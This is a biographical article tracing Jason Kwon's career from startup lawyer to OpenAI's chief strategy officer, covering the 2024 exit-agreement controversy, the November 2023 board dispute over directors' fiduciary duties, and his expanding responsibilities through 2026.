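# Jason Kwon: career from technology lawyer to chief strategy officer of OpenAI

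## Education, software work and legal practice before OpenAI

Jason Kwon is a lawyer and technology executive who has been chief strategy officer of OpenAI since July 2023. His responsibilities include its legal, policy and risk work, so he has a role in how the company deals with courts and regulators and how it governs itself. He began his career in software, then spent years as a lawyer for startups and the funds that invest in them.

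### Degrees and software work

Kwon has a BA from Georgetown University and a JD, the standard American law degree, from the University of California, Berkeley. Before he practised law, he worked as a software engineer and as a product manager (the person who decides what software should do and what engineers should build first). Sam Altman wrote in *Welcome x 11* (2016), a staff announcement from before he ran OpenAI full time, that Kwon held these jobs "at several startups". Nobody has published their names.

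Kwon's standard biography appears, with small variations, on event pages such as Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon* and on the site of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It lists his degrees and most of his jobs, but no years. So there is no published date for either degree, his admission to the bar or his time in software, and these pages don't show how long he worked as an engineer. The first firm date in his career is March 2016, by which time he had already held two legal jobs.

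### Associate at Goodwin

The earlier of the two was at Goodwin, then called Goodwin Procter, a Boston law firm with a large startup practice in California. According to GlobeSt's *How Goodwin Became a Household Name in California's Startup Community* (2019), the firm had made its name in Silicon Valley in less than 15 years. In a survey by Kruze Consulting, it had about 11 percent of startup clients in 2018 and was the only East Coast firm among the top five. Kwon had left by early 2016, so these figures postdate his time there.

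How long before 2016 Kwon was at Goodwin can only be inferred. Legal Dive, a trade publication for in-house lawyers, reported in August 2023 that he was there during roughly the same period as Che Chang, who later succeeded him as OpenAI's general counsel. Chang spent about six years at Amazon and had joined OpenAI a couple of years before the article, so the two probably overlapped at Goodwin some time before about 2015. Chang worked there on technology transactions for clients including Reddit and Twilio. Kwon's own clients and practice group are undocumented.

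An associate is a salaried lawyer who ranks below a law firm's partners. Associates usually work for several of the firm's clients at once and make few decisions. When a startup raises money, an associate might draft the new share terms, check the list of who owns what, and collect signatures. A partner is responsible for the advice, and the client decides whether to sign.

Law firms that serve startups also represent investors. Goodwin says another of its lawyers advises companies from formation through public offerings, and advises venture capital investors on their deals. A lawyer's duty of loyalty generally prevents a firm from representing both sides in the same negotiation, but over a few years an associate in such a practice may well work for a founder in one financing and an investor in the next. There is no record of whether Kwon did so, though his next two jobs were on the investors'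 side.

### Assistant general counsel at Khosla Ventures

Kwon went from Goodwin to be assistant general counsel at Khosla Ventures, the venture capital firm of Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Venture capital firms raise money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and use it to buy stakes in young companies. An assistant general counsel works under the general counsel, the senior in-house lawyer who runs an organisation's legal department.

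A lawyer who moves in-house has only one client. At an investment firm, the lawyer represents the firm and its funds, not the startups they invest in or the founders who may ask for legal advice. This is easy to forget, because investors and founders tend to be on friendly terms and want the same company to succeed. Their interests still conflict over price, control of the board, and who gets paid first if the company sells for less than they hoped.

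The in-house lawyer also decides more than an associate does. The firm's partners choose the investments, but their lawyer typically judges which contract terms to accept, which to contest, and when to hire an outside firm like Goodwin. Kwon held the Khosla post until he moved to Y Combinator in early 2016. The date he started at Khosla is not public.

### General counsel of YC Continuity

On 11 March 2016, Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), announced that Kwon was "joining YC as a lawyer". Y Combinator takes in groups of very young companies, invests a small sum in each and coaches them for a few months. Altman announced ten other newcomers in the same post, including Brad Lightcap, who later became OpenAI's chief operating officer.

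Kwon was general counsel of YC Continuity, Y Combinator's fund for investing in later funding rounds, according to his own biography and Legal Dive's report. Short accounts of his career can blur this role. The accelerator as a whole has a separate general counsel, and the podcast Law disrupted introduced Carolynn Levy in that position. In his announcement, Altman assigned Lightcap to YC Continuity but Kwon only to "YC", so Kwon may have become the fund's general counsel on arrival or later.

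The fund was five months old. Altman (2015) wrote in *YC Continuity* that founders had asked for it and that Ali Rowghani, a former chief operating officer of Twitter, would run it. It had $700 million, according to Business Insider's *The most elite school for Silicon Valley startups just threw a wrench*, and would invest only in Y Combinator companies. It would lead or join large, late rounds that it found attractive, sometimes taking a board seat. It would also use the accelerator's "pro rata" rights in every round that valued a company below $300 million.

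A pro rata right lets an existing shareholder buy enough of a new share issue to keep its percentage. For example, a fund holds 7% of a hypothetical startup worth $200 million, and the startup sells $50 million of new shares, which makes it worth $250 million. The new shares are a fifth of the enlarged company, so if the fund buys none of them, its stake shrinks to 5.6%. Its pro rata right lets it buy 7% of the round for $3.5 million. This adds 1.4% of the enlarged company to its stake and brings it back to 7%.

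The starting figure is realistic. Entrepreneur reported when the fund opened that the accelerator typically paid $120,000 for about 7 percent of each company. Keeping that stake through the single round in the illustration would cost some 29 times as much as acquiring it, which helps to explain why Y Combinator needed a separate pool of money. (In practice a company raising $50 million has usually raised money before, so the 7% would already have shrunk unless the accelerator had bought in each time.)

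For an investment like this one, the fund's lawyer starts with the old contracts, checking whether the right exists, whether the company has given proper notice of the round, and how many days the fund has to reply. If the accelerator made the first investment through one legal entity and the growth fund is another, the lawyer must check whether the right can pass between them. The $300 million limit also needs a lawyer's attention, because Altman's post does not specify whether the valuation is the one before or after the new money comes in. A company worth $260 million that raises $50 million is under the limit before the new money is counted and over it afterward.

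None of this involves choosing the company. Altman had made investments below the limit almost automatic because, if Y Combinator bought into only some of its graduates' rounds, outside investors would treat each absence as a warning from the people who knew the company best. He also promised that the fund would not lead seed rounds or ordinary Series A rounds, the first two stages of outside investment, because it would then be competing with the early investors its startups relied on. Business Insider still expected the fund to compete with the same venture firms a few years later.

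The larger deals called for more judgement. When a fund puts one of its people on a startup's board, that director owes the company a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on its behalf, while the fund wants the best return on its own shares. The fund's lawyer has to notice when that duty conflicts with the fund's interest, for instance when the startup is negotiating a new funding round with the fund itself.

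The accelerator's legal staff had a different mix of work. Y Combinator's *Promotions at YC* describes Alex Petersen, a senior lawyer there, as handling investments in each new batch, working on portfolio companies' later financings and sales, and helping founders. Batch investments are small, numerous and made on largely uniform terms, while growth rounds are larger and negotiated individually.

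### General counsel of ZeroDown

Kwon was next general counsel of ZeroDown, a housing startup in San Francisco, according to Legal Dive. His standard biography omits the job. Abhijeet Dwivedi, Hari Viswanathan and Laks Srini, former colleagues at the human-resources software company Zenefits, founded ZeroDown in 2018, according to Soma Capital's *ZeroDown*.

The best evidence for when Kwon was at ZeroDown is Y Combinator's interview *Laks Srini on Making Homeownership in Reach with ZeroDown*, published on 11 December 2019. Describing his recent hires, Srini said "our GC is from YC Continuity". He did not name the person, but the description fits Kwon, who had therefore very probably joined ZeroDown by the end of 2019. The exact dates when he left YC Continuity and joined ZeroDown are not public.

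ZeroDown had about 17 people at the time and a complicated product. A customer with a good income but too little saved for a down payment picked a house, and ZeroDown bought it outright. The customer moved in and made monthly payments, earning a credit worth 0.25% of the home's price each month. Between the second and fifth years, the customer could put the credits towards buying the house. On a $1.4 million home, a price Srini mentioned, the credit comes to $3,500 a month, or $210,000 after five years. ZeroDown charged $10,000 up front and took a share of the estate agent's commission.

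A general counsel at a company like this has one client, as an investor's lawyer does, but that client is the business that takes the investment and is bound by its terms. The business is not quite the same as its founders. The founders and the board make the business decisions, and the general counsel tells them which ones carry legal risk and how much, chooses the outside lawyers, and settles the wording of contracts that hundreds of customers will sign. A company of 17 people rarely has much of a legal department, and Srini wanted recruits who could do the work themselves and build a team later.

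ZeroDown's model would have raised many legal questions for whoever held the job. Its customers rented a house while accumulating a claim on it, an arrangement that partly resembles a lease and partly a loan, which consumer law treats differently. ZeroDown was also two businesses, a technology company and a property fund that owned the houses, which had to settle what each owed the other. Customers needed to know what would happen to their homes if the startup failed. Srini said the fund had backup servicers, outside firms that could take over and honour the contracts. The company also planned to open in Austin and Seattle within months, so it would have to deal with the property law of two more states. Which of these matters Kwon handled, and how, is undocumented.

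Lawyers who make this move give up variety. David Willbrand left the firm Thompson Hine after 17 years as a partner to become the first legal chief of another property startup. He said he would miss his other startup clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Co-Founder’s Real Estate Unicorn Hires First Legal Chief*. Kwon had narrowed his practice more gradually, working at two investment firms in between.

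### Links to Sam Altman before OpenAI

Kwon's path had crossed Altman's at each of his last two employers. Altman was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, including when Kwon joined its YC Continuity fund and for at least most of his time there. According to PYMNTS's *Gmail Creator Joins Silicon Valley Startup Incubator*, Altman wrote during a reshuffle that he would divide his time among Y Combinator's three investment programmes, including YC Continuity.

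The second link is Altman's investment in ZeroDown. Fintech Nexus' *ZeroDown Looks to Expand Homeownership in Bay Area* (12 June 2019) reported that the company had raised $30 million from Altman, by then the former president of Y Combinator, and the venture firm Goodwater Capital. Nobody has published the month of Kwon's move, so it is unclear whether he joined ZeroDown before or after Altman invested. ZeroDown had also been through Y Combinator's programme, and its marketing lead had worked at the accelerator, so it was not unusual for a lawyer to move from the fund to the startup.

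Kwon and Altman therefore had some years of professional contact before OpenAI, where Altman was chief executive, hired Kwon as general counsel in 2021. There is no record of how closely they had worked together or how OpenAI came to choose Kwon.

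## General counsel of OpenAI, 2021 to 2023

### A business under a charity's control

When Kwon became general counsel in 2021, OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. Its founders had started it in 2015 as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give equity to staff. The subsidiary capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

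The subsidiary was a chain of companies. OpenAI OpCo employed the staff, Aestas held their equity as "units", and OpenAI GP, which the nonprofit owned, managed Aestas. The cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) carries a notice to anyone holding an interest that the mission takes precedence over profit and that the company "may never make a profit".

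This structure had caused a legal argument before Kwon arrived. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's report that a board member, Holden Karnofsky, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show that Karnofsky voted against it. An attorney for the board warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining.

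### Who the client was

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2022), a lawyer who works for an organisation represents the organisation, which acts through the people with authority to speak for it. This is a model rule that states adapt, and California has its own version. A chief executive gives the general counsel most of their instructions and can usually fire them, but is not the client. If the lawyer learns that an executive is breaking the law in a way that could seriously harm the organisation, the lawyer may have to report it to someone above that executive, and if necessary to the organisation's highest authority. The D.C. Bar explains in a comment on its version that this is ordinarily the board of directors, though the law sometimes places the highest authority elsewhere, for example with a corporation's independent directors.

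OpenAI's highest authority was a charity's board with a duty to the mission, so its general counsel could not assume that a product launch or a deal with an investor was good for the client because it was good for the business. In an ordinary company, the board and the shareholders want roughly the same thing, and the lawyer can usually take the client's interest to be lawful profit. The interests of the charity and its subsidiaries could also conflict, most obviously over how much of the business the charity should give up and at what price, which was Karnofsky's complaint. Altman also sat on the nonprofit's board, so a general counsel who went over his head to the board would have been taking the matter to a group that included him.

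Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board, and that she then checked with Kwon, according to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). The exchange with Kwon probably happened after his promotion in July 2023.

### The legal department before and after ChatGPT

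Che Chang joined as OpenAI's second lawyer in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). By October 2025, the legal department had roughly 90 lawyers.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chang told Bloomberg Law that "we had no idea that ChatGPT was going to be big". Two months later Microsoft announced a new investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. OpenAI had become a consumer business with a very large partner, but its legal department was still tiny.

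Privacy regulators were the first to cause problems for OpenAI. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, objected to the company's use of personal data to train its model, and OpenAI had to take ChatGPT offline there. Chang said the lawyers spent the first year reacting to events and trying to "keep our head above water".

The lawsuits began that summer. Legal Dive reported that a California law firm had accused OpenAI of scraping millions of people's data from the internet without permission, and that the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors had sued for copyright infringement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating whether OpenAI's data security practices were unfair or deceptive and whether it had put consumers at risk.

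Most of this came in the last weeks of Kwon's time as general counsel. News of the federal inquiry broke in July 2023, the month Chang succeeded him. OpenAI also hired Renny Hwang from Google that month to run litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Supercool’* (2023). Hwang was apparently its first in-house litigator, so the company would have relied on outside firms for court work during nearly all of Kwon's tenure. The New York Times did not sue until December 2023, so that case fell to Chang.

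There is little public evidence of what Kwon himself did in these matters. Legal Dive places him in the post before and during the launch of ChatGPT, but his advice on the launch, his part in the Microsoft negotiations and his dealings with the Garante are unknown. The general counsel of a company with so few lawyers probably had a hand in an investment as large as Microsoft's, but the only basis for saying so is his job title. There is more evidence of his involvement in the exit agreements, because his name is on the paperwork.

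### How the exit agreements worked

Many OpenAI employees received most of their expected pay as equity. Under the standard terms of the Aestas agreement, a quarter of a grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest vested monthly over the next three years, so someone who left after two years had earned half of it. Technology workers generally regard vested equity as their own property, much like salary already paid.

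The Aestas agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims over anything that had happened so far. If an employee did not sign, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, and could demand the return of money it had already paid out on them. Employers often ask departing staff for a release, typically in exchange for severance pay. This one was unusual because of what employees could lose by refusing, and because the agreement left the wording of the release for the company to approve, so staff who accepted units could not know what else they would later have to sign.

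The papers that OpenAI (2024) prepared for people who resigned had two parts. The first, a letter confirming the resignation, repeated the 60-day condition and formally ended the person's membership of Aestas, which started the 60-day period.

The second was the release itself. Employees who signed would keep the units they had already earned and get nothing more. In return, they gave up their legal claims against OpenAI, agreed to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and promised not to make disparaging statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. That last promise had no end date, and an employee who broke it could lose the equity and owe OpenAI's legal costs. The release made exceptions for giving information to government agencies and for labour rights that a contract cannot waive.

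The release lapsed unless the employee signed it within seven days, compared with 60 days in the Aestas agreement. Vox found that OpenAI held people to the shorter limit. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative refused. A second asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book".

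Another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that without a signature he would be shut out of future tender offers, which are sales that a private company organises so that staff can turn shares into cash. OpenAI's staff could not sell on a stock exchange instead, and the Aestas agreement let the manager decide who could take part in tender offers. Equity that its owner can never sell is worth very little, so this threat put much the same pressure on him as the earlier one, while OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not cancelled anyone's units. Vox could not establish who had authorised the new threat.

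### Whose signatures were on the documents

Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published in Vox on 17 May 2024, revealed the lifelong ban on criticism. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". On 22 May, Vox published a second report with the documents, which had executives' names on them.

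| Document | Effect | Signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, 10 April 2023 | Cancelled the units of leavers who did not sign a release within 60 days, and let the manager choose who could sell | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Departure letter, 2024 | Told leavers that they had to sign a release to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, with Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| General release, 2024 | Banned disparagement with no end date, and lapsed after seven days | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

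Kwon signed for OpenAI GP, the company that managed Aestas. His title on the letter is "General Counsel", although by 2024 he had been chief strategy officer for months. Staff were probably reusing a form from before July 2023. If so, he may never have looked at the individual letters, but he had signed their wording.

In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019, two years before he arrived, and that the team had noticed it about a month before he wrote. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he added. His public statement was more general. After Vox asked how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon said, "We are sorry for the distress this has caused great people", but OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

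Kwon took the blame for the slow discovery, but not for the policy. His account is also hard to reconcile with the letter, which tells departing employees that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their units. A lawyer who read that sentence would have known that vested equity depended on a signature. The letter does not mention the ban on criticism, which appears only in the release that Lightcap signed. Kwon's signature on the letter is therefore fairly good evidence that he knew about the threat to equity, but much weaker evidence that he knew about the lifelong ban on criticism. He may also have approved a standard form without reading it closely, which would be a more ordinary failing, though an awkward one for a general counsel.

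Altman's signature appears three times on the Aestas agreement, which raises the same difficulty for his claim of ignorance. In April 2025, twelve former employees sought to intervene in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known.

### Responsibility for the terms

Kwon's critics point first to his job, because his department would normally have written or at least approved company-wide legal forms such as the exit papers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Piper found it hard to understand how executives could have signed these documents without realising what was going on.

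Kwon has a partial defence in that his client was OpenAI, so he owed his professional loyalty to the company and departing staff needed their own lawyers. The American Bar Association requires a company's lawyer to explain who the client is when dealing with employees whose interests conflict with the company's. But there is no evidence that Kwon dealt with the departing staff himself, and Vox attributes the emails pressing them to sign only to company representatives.

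However, a charity controlled his client, and its mission was supposed to come before profit. The charity's board needed to know if the business was drifting away from that mission, and people who had just left were among the most likely to say so. Terms that silenced them protected the company's reputation but made it harder for the board to supervise the company. This is a more serious charge than harshness towards staff, because it means the terms were bad for the client too. A person close to OpenAI made a related complaint to Vox, that documents meant to put the mission first had instead created several ways to retaliate against critics.

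Kwon inherited the provision and had very few lawyers to review old paperwork. By his and Altman's accounts, the company had found the problem and begun to fix it before Vox published anything. But he had been general counsel for about two years without changing the provision, and during that time the company restated the Aestas agreement with the 60-day condition in it.

OpenAI's main reply was that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. It also said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked next. Vox reported no cancelled units. Even so, most of the former employees in its account gave in to the threat.

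OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause, unless the obligation was mutual, and said it was notifying them. When Vox published its second report, OpenAI had not yet committed to letting people who refused to sign take part in future tender offers.

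## Chief strategy officer: duties and place in the leadership

### From general counsel to chief strategy officer

Kwon became chief strategy officer in July 2023, after a little over two years as general counsel, according to a 2024 guide to OpenAI's leaders in the Observer. His deputy, Che Chang, succeeded him as general counsel. Legal Dive reported both promotions that August.

No law defines a chief strategy officer's duties, and a company can add or remove them, whereas a general counsel must be a licensed lawyer and has a lawyer's professional duties. Chief strategy officers often plan acquisitions and watch competitors. The Observer described Kwon's job in roughly those terms, saying that he oversaw strategy, "particularly investments". His official biographies instead list departments, starting with policy, legal and social impact research. The biographies are probably the better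 guide, because speakers or their employers normally supply them.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a product that a new state law may restrict. The general counsel estimates how likely a court is to find a breach and what it would cost. An executive who directs both the legal and policy departments can also send staff to ask the legislature to amend the law, and can decide how much time each department should spend on the matter.

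Putting these departments under one person makes OpenAI less likely to argue one thing in court and another to a legislature. But lawyers sometimes have to tell their colleagues to stop, while a policy team tries to secure the company's freedom to go ahead. If both answer to the same executive, he may settle on his own a disagreement that the chief executive or the board would have wanted to hear about.

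An opponent in a lawsuit has a better chance of obtaining the emails Kwon writes as chief strategy officer than those he wrote as general counsel. US courts protect confidential messages in which a client seeks legal advice, but generally not business advice, even when it comes from a lawyer.

### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

Kwon had held the new post for about four months when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Three of the six board members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Brockman, who chaired the board, had no part in the decision and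 resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

On Saturday night Kwon told employees in a memo that OpenAI was "optimistic" about Altman and Brockman rejoining, Fortune (2023) reported. The board had not reversed its decision, so he was in effect telling staff that management expected to overturn it. By Sunday he, Murati and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap were pressing for a new board, according to Bloomberg. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

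On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had offered to set up a research group under Altman and Brockman, which they could join. Legal.io's *OpenAI* named Kwon and Chang among the employees making the threat. Sutskever also signed, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, under a new board of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce.

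The letter was a form of industrial action for most employees, but it was more awkward for Chang because his client was the organisation, not its chief executive. A lawyer may resign, but Chang was threatening to resign to make his client's directors give way. Kwon was no longer the company's lawyer, but he directed the legal department. With both men against them, the directors could hardly expect neutral advice from OpenAI's legal staff. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) found it unclear whether the directors had consulted outside advisers before the dismissal, and thought any consultation had been cursory.

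### The argument over the directors' duty

*One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarises a Wall Street Journal interview in which Toner described a confrontation with an OpenAI lawyer. The lawyer told her that firing Altman might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. She replied that even the company's destruction might fit its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people) benefits humanity.

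Robison did not name the lawyer. Kwon and Chang both fit the description, as lawyers among the executives pressing the board, so her report alone does not settle whether Kwon made the argument. He did join the threat to resign, and the staff letter made a similar complaint, accusing the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" the mission.

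The case against the directors was that the nonprofit could do little for its mission without the business it controlled, which was about to lose nearly all its staff. Directors who let that happen would be throwing away the nonprofit's most important asset. Since the employees had demanded a new board, the directors could save the business by resigning.

In her reply, Toner treated the company as a means of achieving its mission. If its chief executive was misleading the people who were supposed to supervise him, the charity did not really control the business, and keeping the company going might not serve the mission. She did not say she wanted OpenAI to collapse, and she told the Journal that the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

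The legal question between them was whose interests the directors had to serve. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's supreme court held that the standards developed for directors of business corporations also apply to directors of nonprofits.

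Foley & Lardner doubted that loyalty to the corporation let the board put "all of humanity" first and ignore investors and employees entirely. It conceded that OpenAI's documents supported the opposite view. The company's charter describes its "primary fiduciary duty" as one to humanity, and investors had agreed that the mission came before profit. Fortune (2023) wrote that the board was powerful partly because it had no duty to earn shareholders a return. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written later to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the directors owed a special fiduciary duty to the charity's beneficiaries, meaning the public.

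Toner has the better argument on loyalty. In *Oberly*, the court applied business standards to directors' conduct but did not make profit a charity's purpose. It wrote that people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. A board may therefore sacrifice a subsidiary for the mission, but it needs a good reason to think the mission will benefit.

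The board's position was weaker on that last point. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued much the same work without a charity overseeing them. Destroying the company might be consistent with the mission in some circumstances, but it is hard to see how it would have been in these.

The directors could also be accused of breaching their duty of care. Foley & Lardner pointed out that the directors had told Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, only minutes before they told the public. They seemed unprepared for the staff's reaction, and they appeared to have ignored a pending tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. These facts support the charge that the directors acted hastily, but they do not show that the directors had to resign. A careful board could also have reopened negotiations or hired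 advisers, and the demand that Toner leave immediately allowed little time for either.

The tender offer also complicates the other side's motives, because many people who signed the letter stood to lose money. Kwon's shareholding at the time is not public. Outside investors were also angry. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had employed Kwon and backed OpenAI early, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. Toner denied that the board had wanted to slow the company down.

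In May 2026 she told jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She gave this as an example of what the board had objected to, and described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Kwon was general counsel when ChatGPT came out. In many companies the general counsel helps prepare what the board sees, but it is unclear whether he did so at OpenAI or whether anyone asked him about telling the directors.

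No court ruled on whether the directors had breached their duties. A charity has no shareholders to sue its board, so enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. The question also became less urgent after Altman returned.

### The departments under Kwon

Three biographies give an idea of how Kwon's responsibilities have changed. The shortest is undated and comes from Gold House, an organisation that promotes Asian Pacific leaders. Stanford Law School published another in 2026 for its Directors' College, a course for company directors. The third accompanied his appearance at a European summit held by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) in September 2026.

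| Biography | Departments he oversees |
|---|---|
| Gold House, undated | Policy, legal, social impact research |
| Stanford Law School, 2026 | Policy, legal, risk, social impact research, people, international |
| GASA, September 2026 | Policy, legal, risk, social impact research, international, marketing, communications |

Kwon took charge of the people department, which handles hiring and staff policy, after Julia Villagra, the chief people officer, left in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI HR Chief Julia Villagra to Exit the Company* (2025) reported her departure. OpenAI told Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Kwon would run the department until Fidji Simo hired a successor. Simo had just joined as chief executive of applications, in charge of OpenAI's products and much of its business.

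The successor was Arvind KC, a former executive at Roblox, Google, Palantir and Meta. OpenAI's *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026) announced the appointment on 24 February 2026. Kwon stopped running the department, but it stayed in his organisation because KC was to report to him, according to Business Today (2026). By September, Kwon's biography no longer mentioned the department. KC may have started reporting to someone else by then, but the date of any change and the new superior's name are not public.

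His other new duties stem largely from Simo's absence. She went on medical leave in April 2026, and in a memo to staff she divided oversight of business and operations among Kwon, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she also moved OpenAI's government work into Kwon's strategy organisation, along with OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with national governments. This probably explains at least part of the "international" work in the Stanford biography. When Simo gave up her post in July, a second memo split her duties among Brockman, Friar and Kwon, Bloomberg reported.

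Hannah Wong, the communications chief, left in January 2026. Kate Rouch stepped down as chief marketing officer in April, and Gary Briggs, once Meta's marketing chief, filled in. By June OpenAI had recruited the marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). It is unclear when in 2026 Kwon took responsibility for marketing or communications, or whether he did more than supervise the people running them.

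### Who reports to whom

Altman, as chief executive, has authority over the whole company. He was also the only OpenAI executive among the eight directors listed in an organisation chart that The Information updated in July 2026. Kwon is not listed as a director, so he has no vote on board decisions, including the choice of chief executive.

Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, reports to Altman, according to The Information. He used to focus on the company's engineering, while most of Kwon's departments deal with governments, courts and the public. Brockman's and Kwon's work overlaps more now than it did before 2026.

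Chang leads the legal department as general counsel. Kwon oversees that department, so Chang presumably reports to him, though professional rules may require Chang to tell the board about serious lawbreaking.

Chris Lehane's job is the hardest to distinguish from Kwon's. Lehane, a political and communications consultant who helped Altman plan his return in November 2023, now leads global affairs, which covers OpenAI's dealings with governments and the wider political world. He also ran the communications team after Wong left. Kwon's biographies say he oversees policy, international work and, by September, communications, which suggests that Lehane runs this work day to day and reports to Kwon. This is an inference from the job descriptions, not a published reporting line.

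It is similarly unclear whom Kwon himself reports to. An executive of his rank would normally report to the chief executive, but Simo's memos show that other senior people could also move work into and out of his organisation.

### Changes in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI announced a new team under Kwon, called Strategic Futures. Its leader, Dean Ball, had been an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball was due to start on 6 July and report to Kwon, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). The team studies the risks of the most advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies, governments and society should relate to one another. It does not build or test models. Its subjects are close to those of Kwon's policy and social impact research teams, and it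 is unclear how the teams divide the work.

Several of Kwon's colleagues left that summer. Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects in April and announced his departure in August. Dresser left the same week, less than a year into the job. Of the three executives who split oversight of the business in April, only Kwon and Friar remained. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted a source who considered the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Brockman presented them as a change in corporate focus.

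OpenAI also lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, who had earlier led a team that worked to keep the company to its mission. Their fields are close to Ball's, but it is unclear whether Strategic Futures took over any of their work.

Kwon had more departments than in 2023, but most of the growth in authority from the changes went to Brockman. He had managed products during Simo's leave, and The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* reported that he then took permanent charge of product strategy. In July CNBC's sources described him as the new second-in-command and said that OpenAI did not plan to replace Simo, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). By August he was also meeting more customers and choosing business leaders.

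Brockman's responsibilities expanded into Kwon's area in November, when OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that she would start in early December and report to Brockman. Her job covers communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media and partnerships, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*. This moves communications, which GASA's biography had listed under Kwon two months earlier, to Brockman's side of the company. Marketing may stay with Kwon, although it overlaps with Hazelbaker's responsibility for the corporate brand.

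That month, OpenAI also named Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, as senior counselor for national security modernization. His role, advising on how the United States and its allies can use AI, is close to Kwon's government work. Driscoll works with OpenAI's senior leadership, but it is not clear whether he reports to Kwon.

### What a prospectus would disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business to investors. In early November 2026 OpenAI was still preparing for a share sale. Brockman had said that it should be ready in 2027, according to Constantin, and neither Constantin nor Forlini mentions a filed prospectus. OpenAI could still have filed a draft confidentially, since the SEC allows this if the company publishes the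 filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

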